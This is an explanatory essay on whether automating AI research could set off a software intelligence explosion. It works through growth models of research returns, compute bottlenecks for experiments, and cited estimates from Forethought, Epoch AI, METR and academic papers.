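In 1998 Yudkowsky imagined one program rewriting itself on existing computers. In the modern version of his claim, AI systems take over the work of AI researchers. Each gain in software efficiency then lets the same chips run more of these systems, and the extra research effort brings the next gain sooner. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware.

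AI developers have not yet handed over all of their research, but they are handing over more of it. At Anthropic, AI did 1% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned his old intuition into a question about returns, namely how much more thinking an AI gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself.

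He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction would level off if each neutron produced fewer than one new neutron on average. In Fermi's reactor the average reached 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later. The output rose this slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return on each round determines whether a reaction grows, but its speed also depends heavily on how long each round takes.

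Yudkowsky set out three positions on the returns to thinking. In the first, a steady gain in performance requires exponentially more computation, so w units of work return only log(w). Investing 1,000 units returns 6.9, and reinvesting those raises the return to 6.915, so progress stops almost immediately. In the second, which he roughly attributed to Hanson, AIs would gradually join the world economy and raise its growth rate. That economy has grown about exponentially for decades, with many intelligent people reinvesting their gains.

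The third position was his own. Human ancestors did not need ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he inferred that better brains had not required exponentially more evolution. He also argued that an AI could use its gains to rewrite its own software, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns, so that some of the curves could be ruled out using the historical record.

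### The model

Economists already had a suitable curve. Let A be software efficiency, measured by how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, and let R be research effort. Then, leaving out a constant,

dA/dt = A^(1 − b) × R^k.

The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, like the β that Bloom and colleagues estimated. The exponent k measures how much extra effort helps at any one time, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.

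If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(1 + k − b).

Each doubling of A then takes 2^(b − k) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if k is larger than b, or equivalently if the returns to research effort, r = k/b, exceed 1. This r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so when r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency.

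Suppose that b is 1 and k is 1.2. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 87%, as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes ten and a half months, and the whole endless series takes

1 / (1 − 0.87) = 7.7 years.

This is the same kind of sum as Yudkowsky's 1996 series, with a less generous ratio than one half.

A k of 1.2 is hard to believe, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. But other exponents can give the same r, and r determines only whether progress accelerates, not how sharply. The series takes 9.2 years with k = 1 and b = 0.83, and about 18 years with k = 0.5 and b = 0.42.

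The next table sets k to 1 and assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days:

| r | First four doublings, in days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30, 60, 120, 240 | progress slows quickly |
| 0.7 | 30, 40, 54, 73 | progress slows, after a 32-fold gain in ten months |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 21 | infinite efficiency after 275 days |
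| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.5 | infinite efficiency after 81 days |

The row for 0.7 matters as much as the infinite results. Although diminishing returns slow progress in that row, a 32-fold gain in ten months would still be faster than effective compute has grown in recent years, and it would happen when AI could already do all AI research.

### Why the series would end

A given set of chips can only do so much, so r must fall to zero as software approaches the best possible use of them. If r started at 1.5 and fell by 0.1 with every tenfold gain in efficiency, progress would keep accelerating until software was 100,000 times as efficient, and then slow down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that this limit is unlikely to lie just above the first AI that can do such research. Humans are presumably the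 first animals intelligent enough to do science, and more intelligent ones are presumably possible. This is a good reason to expect some room for improvement, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, whereas real developers have to finish one model before they can use it to build the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that capability can become infinite by a finite date only if generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite period. Times that halve with each generation, as in Yudkowsky's series, meet this condition, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. If training always takes at least some fixed time, capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, however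 large each improvement is.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that every generation takes three months, that the first doubles efficiency, and that each later one brings twice as many doublings as the last. After a year, efficiency has grown by

2^(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 2^15, or about 33,000-fold.

Such growth is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity. Ord thinks we should expect it by default if returns are high enough and generation times stop shrinking.

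Developers might also shorten the generations. In an example from Forethought, better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient, and developers use this gain to train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Developers could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. But Chan and colleagues note that training can now take three months or more, and that nobody has direct evidence of how much such methods could achieve.

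Another of Ord's reservations applies to everything calculated from r. If A is the number of AI researchers the chips can run, the model describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But a very large number of human-level researchers is not a superintelligence, and the equation does not show that they would build one.

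### What is r?

When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For computer algorithms in general, Forethought cites a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. The number of American programmers and computer-science graduates grew about 7% a year, which gives an r of 28/7, or 4. Eth and Davidson advise taking this figure "with an especially large grain of salt".

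They also collected estimates by Epoch AI for particular fields:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Computer vision has the most relevant data of the five, and even there the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field, so a change in their average ability would distort the result.

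Eth and Davidson adjusted these figures both up and down. The estimate for vision covers only the efficiency of training. It leaves out improvements that developers make after training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities, which might double it again. Their best guess for AI software was therefore 1 to 4. They then reduced it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more hardware for their experiments, whereas in this scenario the hardware is fixed. These adjustments are guesses, and they are large enough to determine whether software could improve itself ever faster.

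A rough calculation shows how sensitive r is to the credit that hardware gets. Suppose that software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year while the effort of researchers grows 1.6-fold, after an allowance for duplicated work and less able recruits. If people deserve all the credit, r is

ln 3.5 / ln 1.6 = 2.7.

But suppose that computing power for research grows fourfold a year and gets 40% of the credit for progress. Total research input then grows by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or 2.3-fold a year, and r for all inputs together is 1.5. On fixed hardware only the human 60% can keep growing, so the relevant figure is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. If software efficiency grows fourfold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the figure is 0.99. With inputs like these, the odds of acceleration are close to even.

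The calculation also assumes that thinking can keep replacing hardware at the same rate. The condition for an explosion becomes much stricter if it can't, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

Chan and 21 colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, lean towards acceleration. They rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r, which fall between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

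Whether r stays constant matters more at the lower end of the range. In the model with k = 1, the pace rises tenfold only after software efficiency has grown by a factor of 10^(r/(r − 1)). For an r of 1.9, this factor is about 130. For 1.2 it is a million, so r would have to stay at 1.2 while software became a million times as efficient. An r of 1.2 is enough for an explosion in the model, but in practice r could easily drop below 1 before anyone noticed much acceleration.

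### Efficiency and capability

In the basic model, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute on those tasks. Suppose that as technology A improves, efficiency grows as A^e and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as A^(−m). An explosion then requires both

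k × e / b > 1 and k × m / ((1 − σ) × b) > 1.

σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, which measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. Tadepalli assumes σ is below 1, so every task remains important.

Each condition rules out a different failure. If only efficiency improves, AI needs very little computing for its own tasks, but the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. When people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can make research at most ten times as fast as with people alone if σ is 0, or about 370 times as fast if σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to handle all of them, and the supply of research labour stops growing.

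For each condition, Tadepalli calculated a version of r from recent data:

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The simulations drew each uncertain input at random from a range of plausible values, 200,000 times. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect what researchers have published. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

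The capability figure comes from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Tadepalli fitted a curve to the lengths of METR's tasks and concluded that each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the remaining human work. That is a lot to infer from 96 test tasks that weren't chosen to represent AI researchers' work. But the capability estimate could be far too high without changing the conclusion that efficiency is the tighter limit.

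The efficiency figure is uncertain. Tadepalli pooled four measurements of efficiency progress and divided the result by the growth of research staff, which has more than doubled every year. Used separately, the four measurements would give 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The lowest counts only the improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments that worked equally well at every scale. On fixed hardware, developers would lose the gains that come from growing scale, so this low figure deserves more weight than an outlier usually gets. But it is probably too low, because researchers may not yet have found all the improvements that work at today's scale.

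Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier. Two other features of the model make it look harder. People always keep some of the tasks, so the model can't describe full automation, and it counts superhuman research judgement only as a gain in efficiency.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that people who expect an intelligence explosion have not supported their assumptions about growth. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that it would then improve at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

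He thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives four further reasons for doubt. First, ideas get harder to find. Regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Second, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. Third, physical limits eventually stop any kind of growth. Fourth, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

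Thorstad also responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that a more intelligent designer builds a proportionally more intelligent machine. Chalmers's example was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He is right, and the same objection applies to measuring r over a decade and extrapolating it over six orders of magnitude.

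His other arguments are less convincing. The value of r already accounts for diminishing returns, so showing that they exist does not show that r is below 1. Moore's law, one of his main examples, is evidence against his view, since the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for chips corresponds to an r of 5. The chess and Go ratings are also poor evidence of slow progress because they are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the expected odds of winning by ten.

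Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson answered Thorstad and other critics in a paper that they introduced in the forum post *rebooting the singularity*. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. The table of doubling times supports them, because an r of 0.7 gives a 32-fold gain in under a year, which would be alarming even if progress then slowed. To support the strong version, they cite measurements of progress in machine learning. Davidson also co-wrote the Forethought report and the paper by Chan and colleagues, so the three works are not independent judgements.

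A commenter on *rebooting the singularity* objected that two copies of an AI are not like two researchers, who bring different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of copying a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would start out identical but could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter agreed that a few copies would help about as much as expected, but thought that a company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots.

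In the model, this disagreement affects how high r must be for progress to accelerate. If doubling the number of copies multiplies useful research effort by only 2^0.8, or 1.74, r must exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25. Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate is above that threshold, but their lowest estimate and Tadepalli's 1.07 are below it.

Thorstad's best historical example is population. Ord describes research by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population grew faster as it got larger, the pattern an r above 1 would produce. In 1960, researchers extended the curve and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Thorstad points out that growth slowed long before that date, and that the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion.

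## Would scarce compute for experiments stop that acceleration?

AI research could also slow down because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. The equation behind r leaves this out. Nobody can work out by thought alone whether a new design will train well, so researchers train trial versions and look at the results. A fixed stock of chips limits how many they can train. A million AI researchers might think of experiments much faster than they could run them, and spend most of their time waiting for chips.

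In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers scarce compute for experiments the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. He imagines a believer who grants that AIs will one day make the best possible use of the chips, but expects progress to continue at whatever high speed it has reached by then. A sceptic replies that progress will have to slow down, because each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last and the chips will already be fully used.

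The answer depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing compute. Hanson told Moravec in 1998 that his model of AI research needed a formula for this, and economists have a standard one.

### Thinking and compute in one formula

Let Y be the pace of software progress, K the compute available for experiments, and L the amount of thinking that people and AIs put into research. Then

Y = (a × K^p + (1 − a) × L^p)^(1/p).

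The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The constant p describes how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p). If p is 1, the inputs add up and either can replace the other. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), so more thinking always helps, but by less and less. If p is negative, research needs both inputs, and the scarcer one eventually limits the rate of progress.

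With a negative p, L^p shrinks towards zero as L grows. Unlimited thinking therefore leaves

Y = (a × K^p)^(1/p) = a^(1/p) × K,

which is a ceiling that only more compute can raise. Suppose that K and L are both 1 today and that a is 0.5, so that 1% more of either input helps equally. The table shows how many times faster than today research would go if thinking increased and compute did not.

| p | Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the thinking | 10,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
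|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

A 10,000-fold increase in thinking is plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that models use roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. That equals the daily work of 20 million researchers, though they allow a factor of ten either way. For a company with 2,000 researchers, 20 million would be a 10,000-fold increase.

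According to Davidson, economists' estimates of p for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery is about 0.7. They argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson couldn't reconstruct the tenfold figure, but he agreed that a ceiling of about six times today's pace would rule out anything very explosive.

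The ceiling also changes the condition for an explosion. So far that condition has been that r, or k/b, is above 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu show that this is the right condition only if p is positive. If p is 0, it becomes

(1 − a) × k/b > 1,

so with a at 0.5, k/b has to be above 2. If p is negative, extra thinking eventually adds nothing, and progress keeps accelerating only if b is negative too, meaning that ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion on their own. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

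Research could still be very fast even if its speed had a ceiling. If p were −0.2 and there were 10,000 times as much thinking, a year's worth of progress would take about 24 days, until diminishing returns slowed it.

### What the companies' spending shows

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They collected data on DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2023. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year.

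They assumed that every company buys the cheapest mix of compute and staff that will get its research done. In that case,

ln(compute per employee) = elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant.

If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, a company with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 will use about three times as much compute per employee, and compute will take up a smaller share of its budget. With an elasticity of 1, it will use ten times as much, and compute's share will stay the same. With an elasticity of 2, it will use a hundred times as much, and compute's share will grow.

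Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies' use of it per employee grew even faster than its relative price fell. Whitfill and Wu's baseline model therefore gives an elasticity of 2.58, which corresponds to a p of about 0.6. At that value, compute and thinking would be good substitutes, and there would be no ceiling on the speedup. By the formula, 10,000 times the thinking would speed up research more than 3,000-fold.

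Their alternative model counts experiments instead of FLOP. As the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. The number of experiments a company can run at close to full scale is

E = x × (research compute / training compute),

where x describes how far an experiment can shrink and still be informative. If a test at a thousandth of full size is good enough, x is 1,000. Putting E into the formula in place of K gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking achieves nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with it.

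Both models account for the same trend, a falling share of spending on staff. Suppose the price of compute halves while an AI company's largest training run grows tenfold. A FLOP now costs half as much, but an experiment a hundredth the size of the largest run costs five times as much. If the company shifts its budget towards compute, an economist who counts FLOP will conclude that it is substituting compute for staff because compute got cheaper. If the economist counts experiments instead, the same shift will look like the company paying more for experiments because staff can't replace them.

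Whitfill and Wu don't firmly choose between the models. The baseline model has better data. But if that model were correct, its answer should not have changed when they accounted for the size of the largest training runs, and it changed completely.

They also tested how much the results depend on particular data and methods:

| Data or method | Elasticity, counting compute | Elasticity, counting near-full-scale experiments |
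|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar in every case, which is fair for experiments but generous for compute. An elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, where the formula has a ceiling, and the estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of almost 0.7, so the true value could easily be below 1 too.

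A more serious weakness in the data is that Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research. They had a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of large experiments a company can run therefore never changes in their data, although the alternative model is supposed to measure the effect of that number. They acknowledge that this could make the model's estimate badly wrong. Their staff counts also include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. A year later, both co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their findings as inconclusive.

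Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, analyzed the intermediate case, where p is 0. A company that spends its money well gets the same benefit from its last dollar of compute as from its last dollar of salaries, so compute's share of research spending indicates how much compute contributes. They estimated this share at 59–75% and used two-thirds. If the supply of chips is fixed, only the remaining third, which comes from researchers' labor, can grow. This lowers their three central estimates of r from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, all too low for an explosion.

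They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency threefold. In natural logarithms, that makes r

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96,

or about 0.3 on fixed chips. The earlier rough calculation, which gave hardware 40% of the credit instead of 67%, came out close to 1. So the prospects for an explosion depend heavily on a share that outsiders have to guess from incomplete accounts.

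Raising the share a from a half to two-thirds also lowers the ceilings on research speed. With unlimited thinking, research becomes 2.8 times as fast instead of 5.7 if p is −0.4, and 7.6 times as fast instead of 32 if p is −0.2.

### How far can the formula stretch?

Davidson thinks p for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, higher than nearly all the estimates from other industries. Part of his argument is that those estimates are weak evidence here, because economists usually see the ratio of labour to machinery vary only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude.

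A short calculation supports this objection. With a at 0.5, doubling the amount of thinking makes research 1.38 times as fast if p is −0.4 and 1.41 times as fast if p is 0. Nobody could reliably tell these apart in real data, yet a p of −0.4 implies a ceiling of 5.7 and a p of 0 implies none. But if this difficulty keeps the data from establishing a low ceiling, it also keeps them from ruling one out.

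Estimates of p also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because people need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory that hires a thousand extra workers next month has nowhere to put them, but in twenty years its owners may have found a process that uses more workers and fewer machines. Davidson thinks fast AIs could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. That seems plausible for rewriting code, but the AIs would also need to learn which small experiments they can trust, and they might have to run large ones to find out.

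Davidson mentions the extreme case of infinitely many AIs doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, which would replace experiments entirely with thought. He doesn't suggest this is practical. The AIs would themselves run on chips and use far more compute than they saved.

The usual estimates also measure what happens when a firm adds workers, but AIs might become more intelligent and think faster too. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was sixfold. If that is right, p can't be as low as −0.4 with a at 0.5, because bringing everyone up to the standard of the best person would speed up progress by more than the maximum those values allow. This is weak evidence, though, because only eight people answered and none of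 them has seen such a company.

Davidson's estimate of p depends largely on his judgement of the maximum speed of research. After asking AI researchers what they would do with unlimited help, he found a maximum below ten times today's pace implausible and one below thirty times somewhat implausible. He concedes that a sceptic could still accept a low maximum.

Chan and colleagues offer a different reason to expect a large speed-up. They point out that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if today's researchers worked a tenth as fast. That is surely true, but the formula also predicts this when the ceiling on the speed-up is low, since losing researchers can slow progress much more than adding them speeds it up. With p at −0.4, a tenth of the thinking makes research about four times slower, while ten times the thinking makes it only 2.4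 times faster.

Davidson also expects it to make little difference early in an explosion whether p is −0.2 or close to 0. The formula only partly supports this. With 100 times the thinking, research goes 6 times as fast if p is −0.2 and 10 times as fast if p is close to 0, a fairly small difference. With 10,000 times the thinking, it goes 15 times as fast in the first case and 100 times as fast in the second. If full automation gave a company a workforce as large as Chan and colleagues estimate, the value of p would matter from the start.

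### Could the experiments get cheaper?

Davidson's most important argument is that research needs experiments, and better software lets each experiment use less compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research whatever the value of p. The ceiling then rises with every improvement in software, and progress can accelerate if k/b is above 1, just as it could if compute and thinking were good substitutes.

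This works only if the experiments don't have to grow. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make the largest training run more powerful by the same factor as the experiments. A company that always trains the best model it can will therefore be able to run no more near-full-scale experiments than before. It could instead stop improving its best model and keep reducing the cost of training and running it, but that would bring the explosion of labour that Ord described rather than an intelligence explosion.

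Davidson replies that near-full-scale experiments can't be essential. The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so for ten years the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet software progress has not slowed. This is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection, but two things weaken it. A single company whose budget grew with its models could have kept running as many large experiments as before. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right about innovations that need scale, growing compute could have made progress look steady even while good ideas were getting scarcer.

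A key question for Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI, is whether improvements that researchers find on small models also work on large ones. Many apparently do, since half of the innovations in Barnett's list needed very little compute. Barnett concluded that limits on compute would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically if nothing else changed. But the other half could include the most valuable innovations, and a limit on compute would make those harder to discover and use.

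Anson Ho draws a similar lesson in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He discusses how some earlier forecasters underestimated the pace of software progress and ignored innovations that depend on scale. Correcting the first error makes an explosion more likely and correcting the second makes it less likely, but nobody has shown which correction is larger.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that past research may be a poor guide here. Researchers had more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that work especially well on small machines, which may be why so many of the algorithms they found need scale. AIs working on fixed chips would have the opposite incentive, and some academic laboratories already work this way. The argument is reasonable, but even if researchers haven't looked very hard for such algorithms, there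 may not be many to find.

AIs could also design their experiments better. Davidson lists stopping failed runs early, choosing more carefully which ideas to test, and making every layer of the software faster. He expects factories to suffer worse bottlenecks than AI companies, because a manufacturer can't test a new design by building a thousandth of a washing machine. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and might learn to do it better.

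Finally, Davidson argues that the formula assumes research is limited by its weakest link, whereas AIs would need only one route to succeed. They might improve the tools and instructions around an existing model, or have models produce better training data. Each route may need a different amount of compute, and the AIs could choose whichever needed least, so the objection holds only if every route is short of compute. This favours Davidson's view, although most of these routes also involve training something to see whether it worked.

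In the end he gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without any new hardware. This is a demanding definition of an explosion, so a large acceleration could still happen without meeting it. The Forethought note calls itself rough research, and a range this wide seems about right for the evidence.

Ho and Whitfill would rather settle the question by experiment. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. But finding out what happens at full scale requires full-scale training runs, which very few organisations can afford.

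### More than one bottleneck

Experiments are only one use of chips, and chips are only one of the things research can run short of. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which the economist Tom Cunningham of METR wrote with eight colleagues in September 2026, treats five possible shortages separately:

| What runs short | How it would hold back progress |
|---|---|
| Human labour | People must still do whatever AI can't, such as judging which problems are worth pursuing |
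| Compute for experiments | AIs have more ideas than they can test |
| Compute for running AIs | The company can't run enough copies of its best researcher |
| Training data | Better algorithms have too little to learn from |
| Compute for training | Better algorithms can't show their full value |

If a company has a fixed stock of chips, running more AI researchers leaves less compute for their experiments and for training the next model. Whitfill and Wu hold each of these amounts fixed, so they do not analyze how the company should divide the total.

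Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress, and people may not be able to write useful examples for models that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, models already learn by attempting problems and checking the results. AI research suits this method fairly well because a model can measure whether a program trains faster, whereas an AI biologist may have to wait for cells to grow.

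Cunningham and colleagues also explain how a bottleneck could turn an explosion into a brief spurt. Suppose a training program has two parts, each taking half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55%. Making it infinitely efficient cuts the total to 50%, so overall efficiency can never more than double. AIs might quickly finish the work that is easy to check, such as making code run faster, after which progress would depend on the slower work of designing new kinds of network.

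A small experiment by METR fits this picture. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, after human contributors had already worked on it for a long time. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per attempt. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about what more capable agents would do.

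For all five shortages together, the paper reduces the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to a product of three numbers:

return on research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI ability from better algorithms > 1.

The first number is r for all research inputs combined. The paper sets it at 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. It measures ability on an index from Epoch AI and takes the third number to be 6.5. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each one-point rise in the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. One point is roughly the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

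The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI was giving engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) = 1.09,

or 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure a probable overestimate, and it covers only the people, who are one input among several. So by this measure, progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

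The margin is smaller than it looks, because 9% is an average over a period when the benefit was growing quickly. AI that can carry out a whole project adds far more to research than AI that only completes lines of code, so the latest points are probably worth more than the early ones. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software progress isn't, the return on research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

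All these calculations keep the hardware fixed, which no successful AI company would do for long. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers. In the fullest version of the paper's model, this second loop can sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. It would run more slowly than the software loop, because manufacturing chips and building data centres takes time.

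## What limits have AI developers met in practice?

No AI company has ever had to work with a fixed stock of chips. In 2025 and 2026 the leading companies kept getting more chips and still ran short.

AI developers used most of their computing power for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs behind models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% went on experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. Epoch AI calculated this share by taking the total from press reports and subtracting what it thought the released models would have cost to train on rented machines, so the 90% also includes the full training of any model that OpenAI never released.

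Whitfill and Wu had assumed that companies spend a third as much on research compute as on training. Epoch AI estimates that they spend up to nine times as much on research as on training. The estimates presumably differ because press reports count many trial runs as training. A company that could get most of its ideas just by thinking would hardly spend that much on trials. The high ratio also helps imitators, who can skip most of the trials once they know what worked.

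In a spring 2026 interview, Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI who studies AI hardware, cited reports that roughly 60% of the companies' computing power went to research and development rather than to serving customers. That September, Anthropic published some figures of its own in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), research that AI carried out used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute during one week in July.

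AI researchers still used a fairly small share of the chips, but their use is growing fast. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, valued OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. If Anthropic's 12% doubled every month and the total stayed the same, it would reach 96% in three months. The two companies' figures aren't strictly comparable, but growth that fast has to stop soon, or the AI researchers will use up the chips their experiments need.

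### Abilities have grown faster than hardware

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's estimates of the length of task that a model completes half the time, and found that this length was doubling about every 110 days. By Redwood Research's figures, the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The comparison is rough because METR has since added harder tasks.

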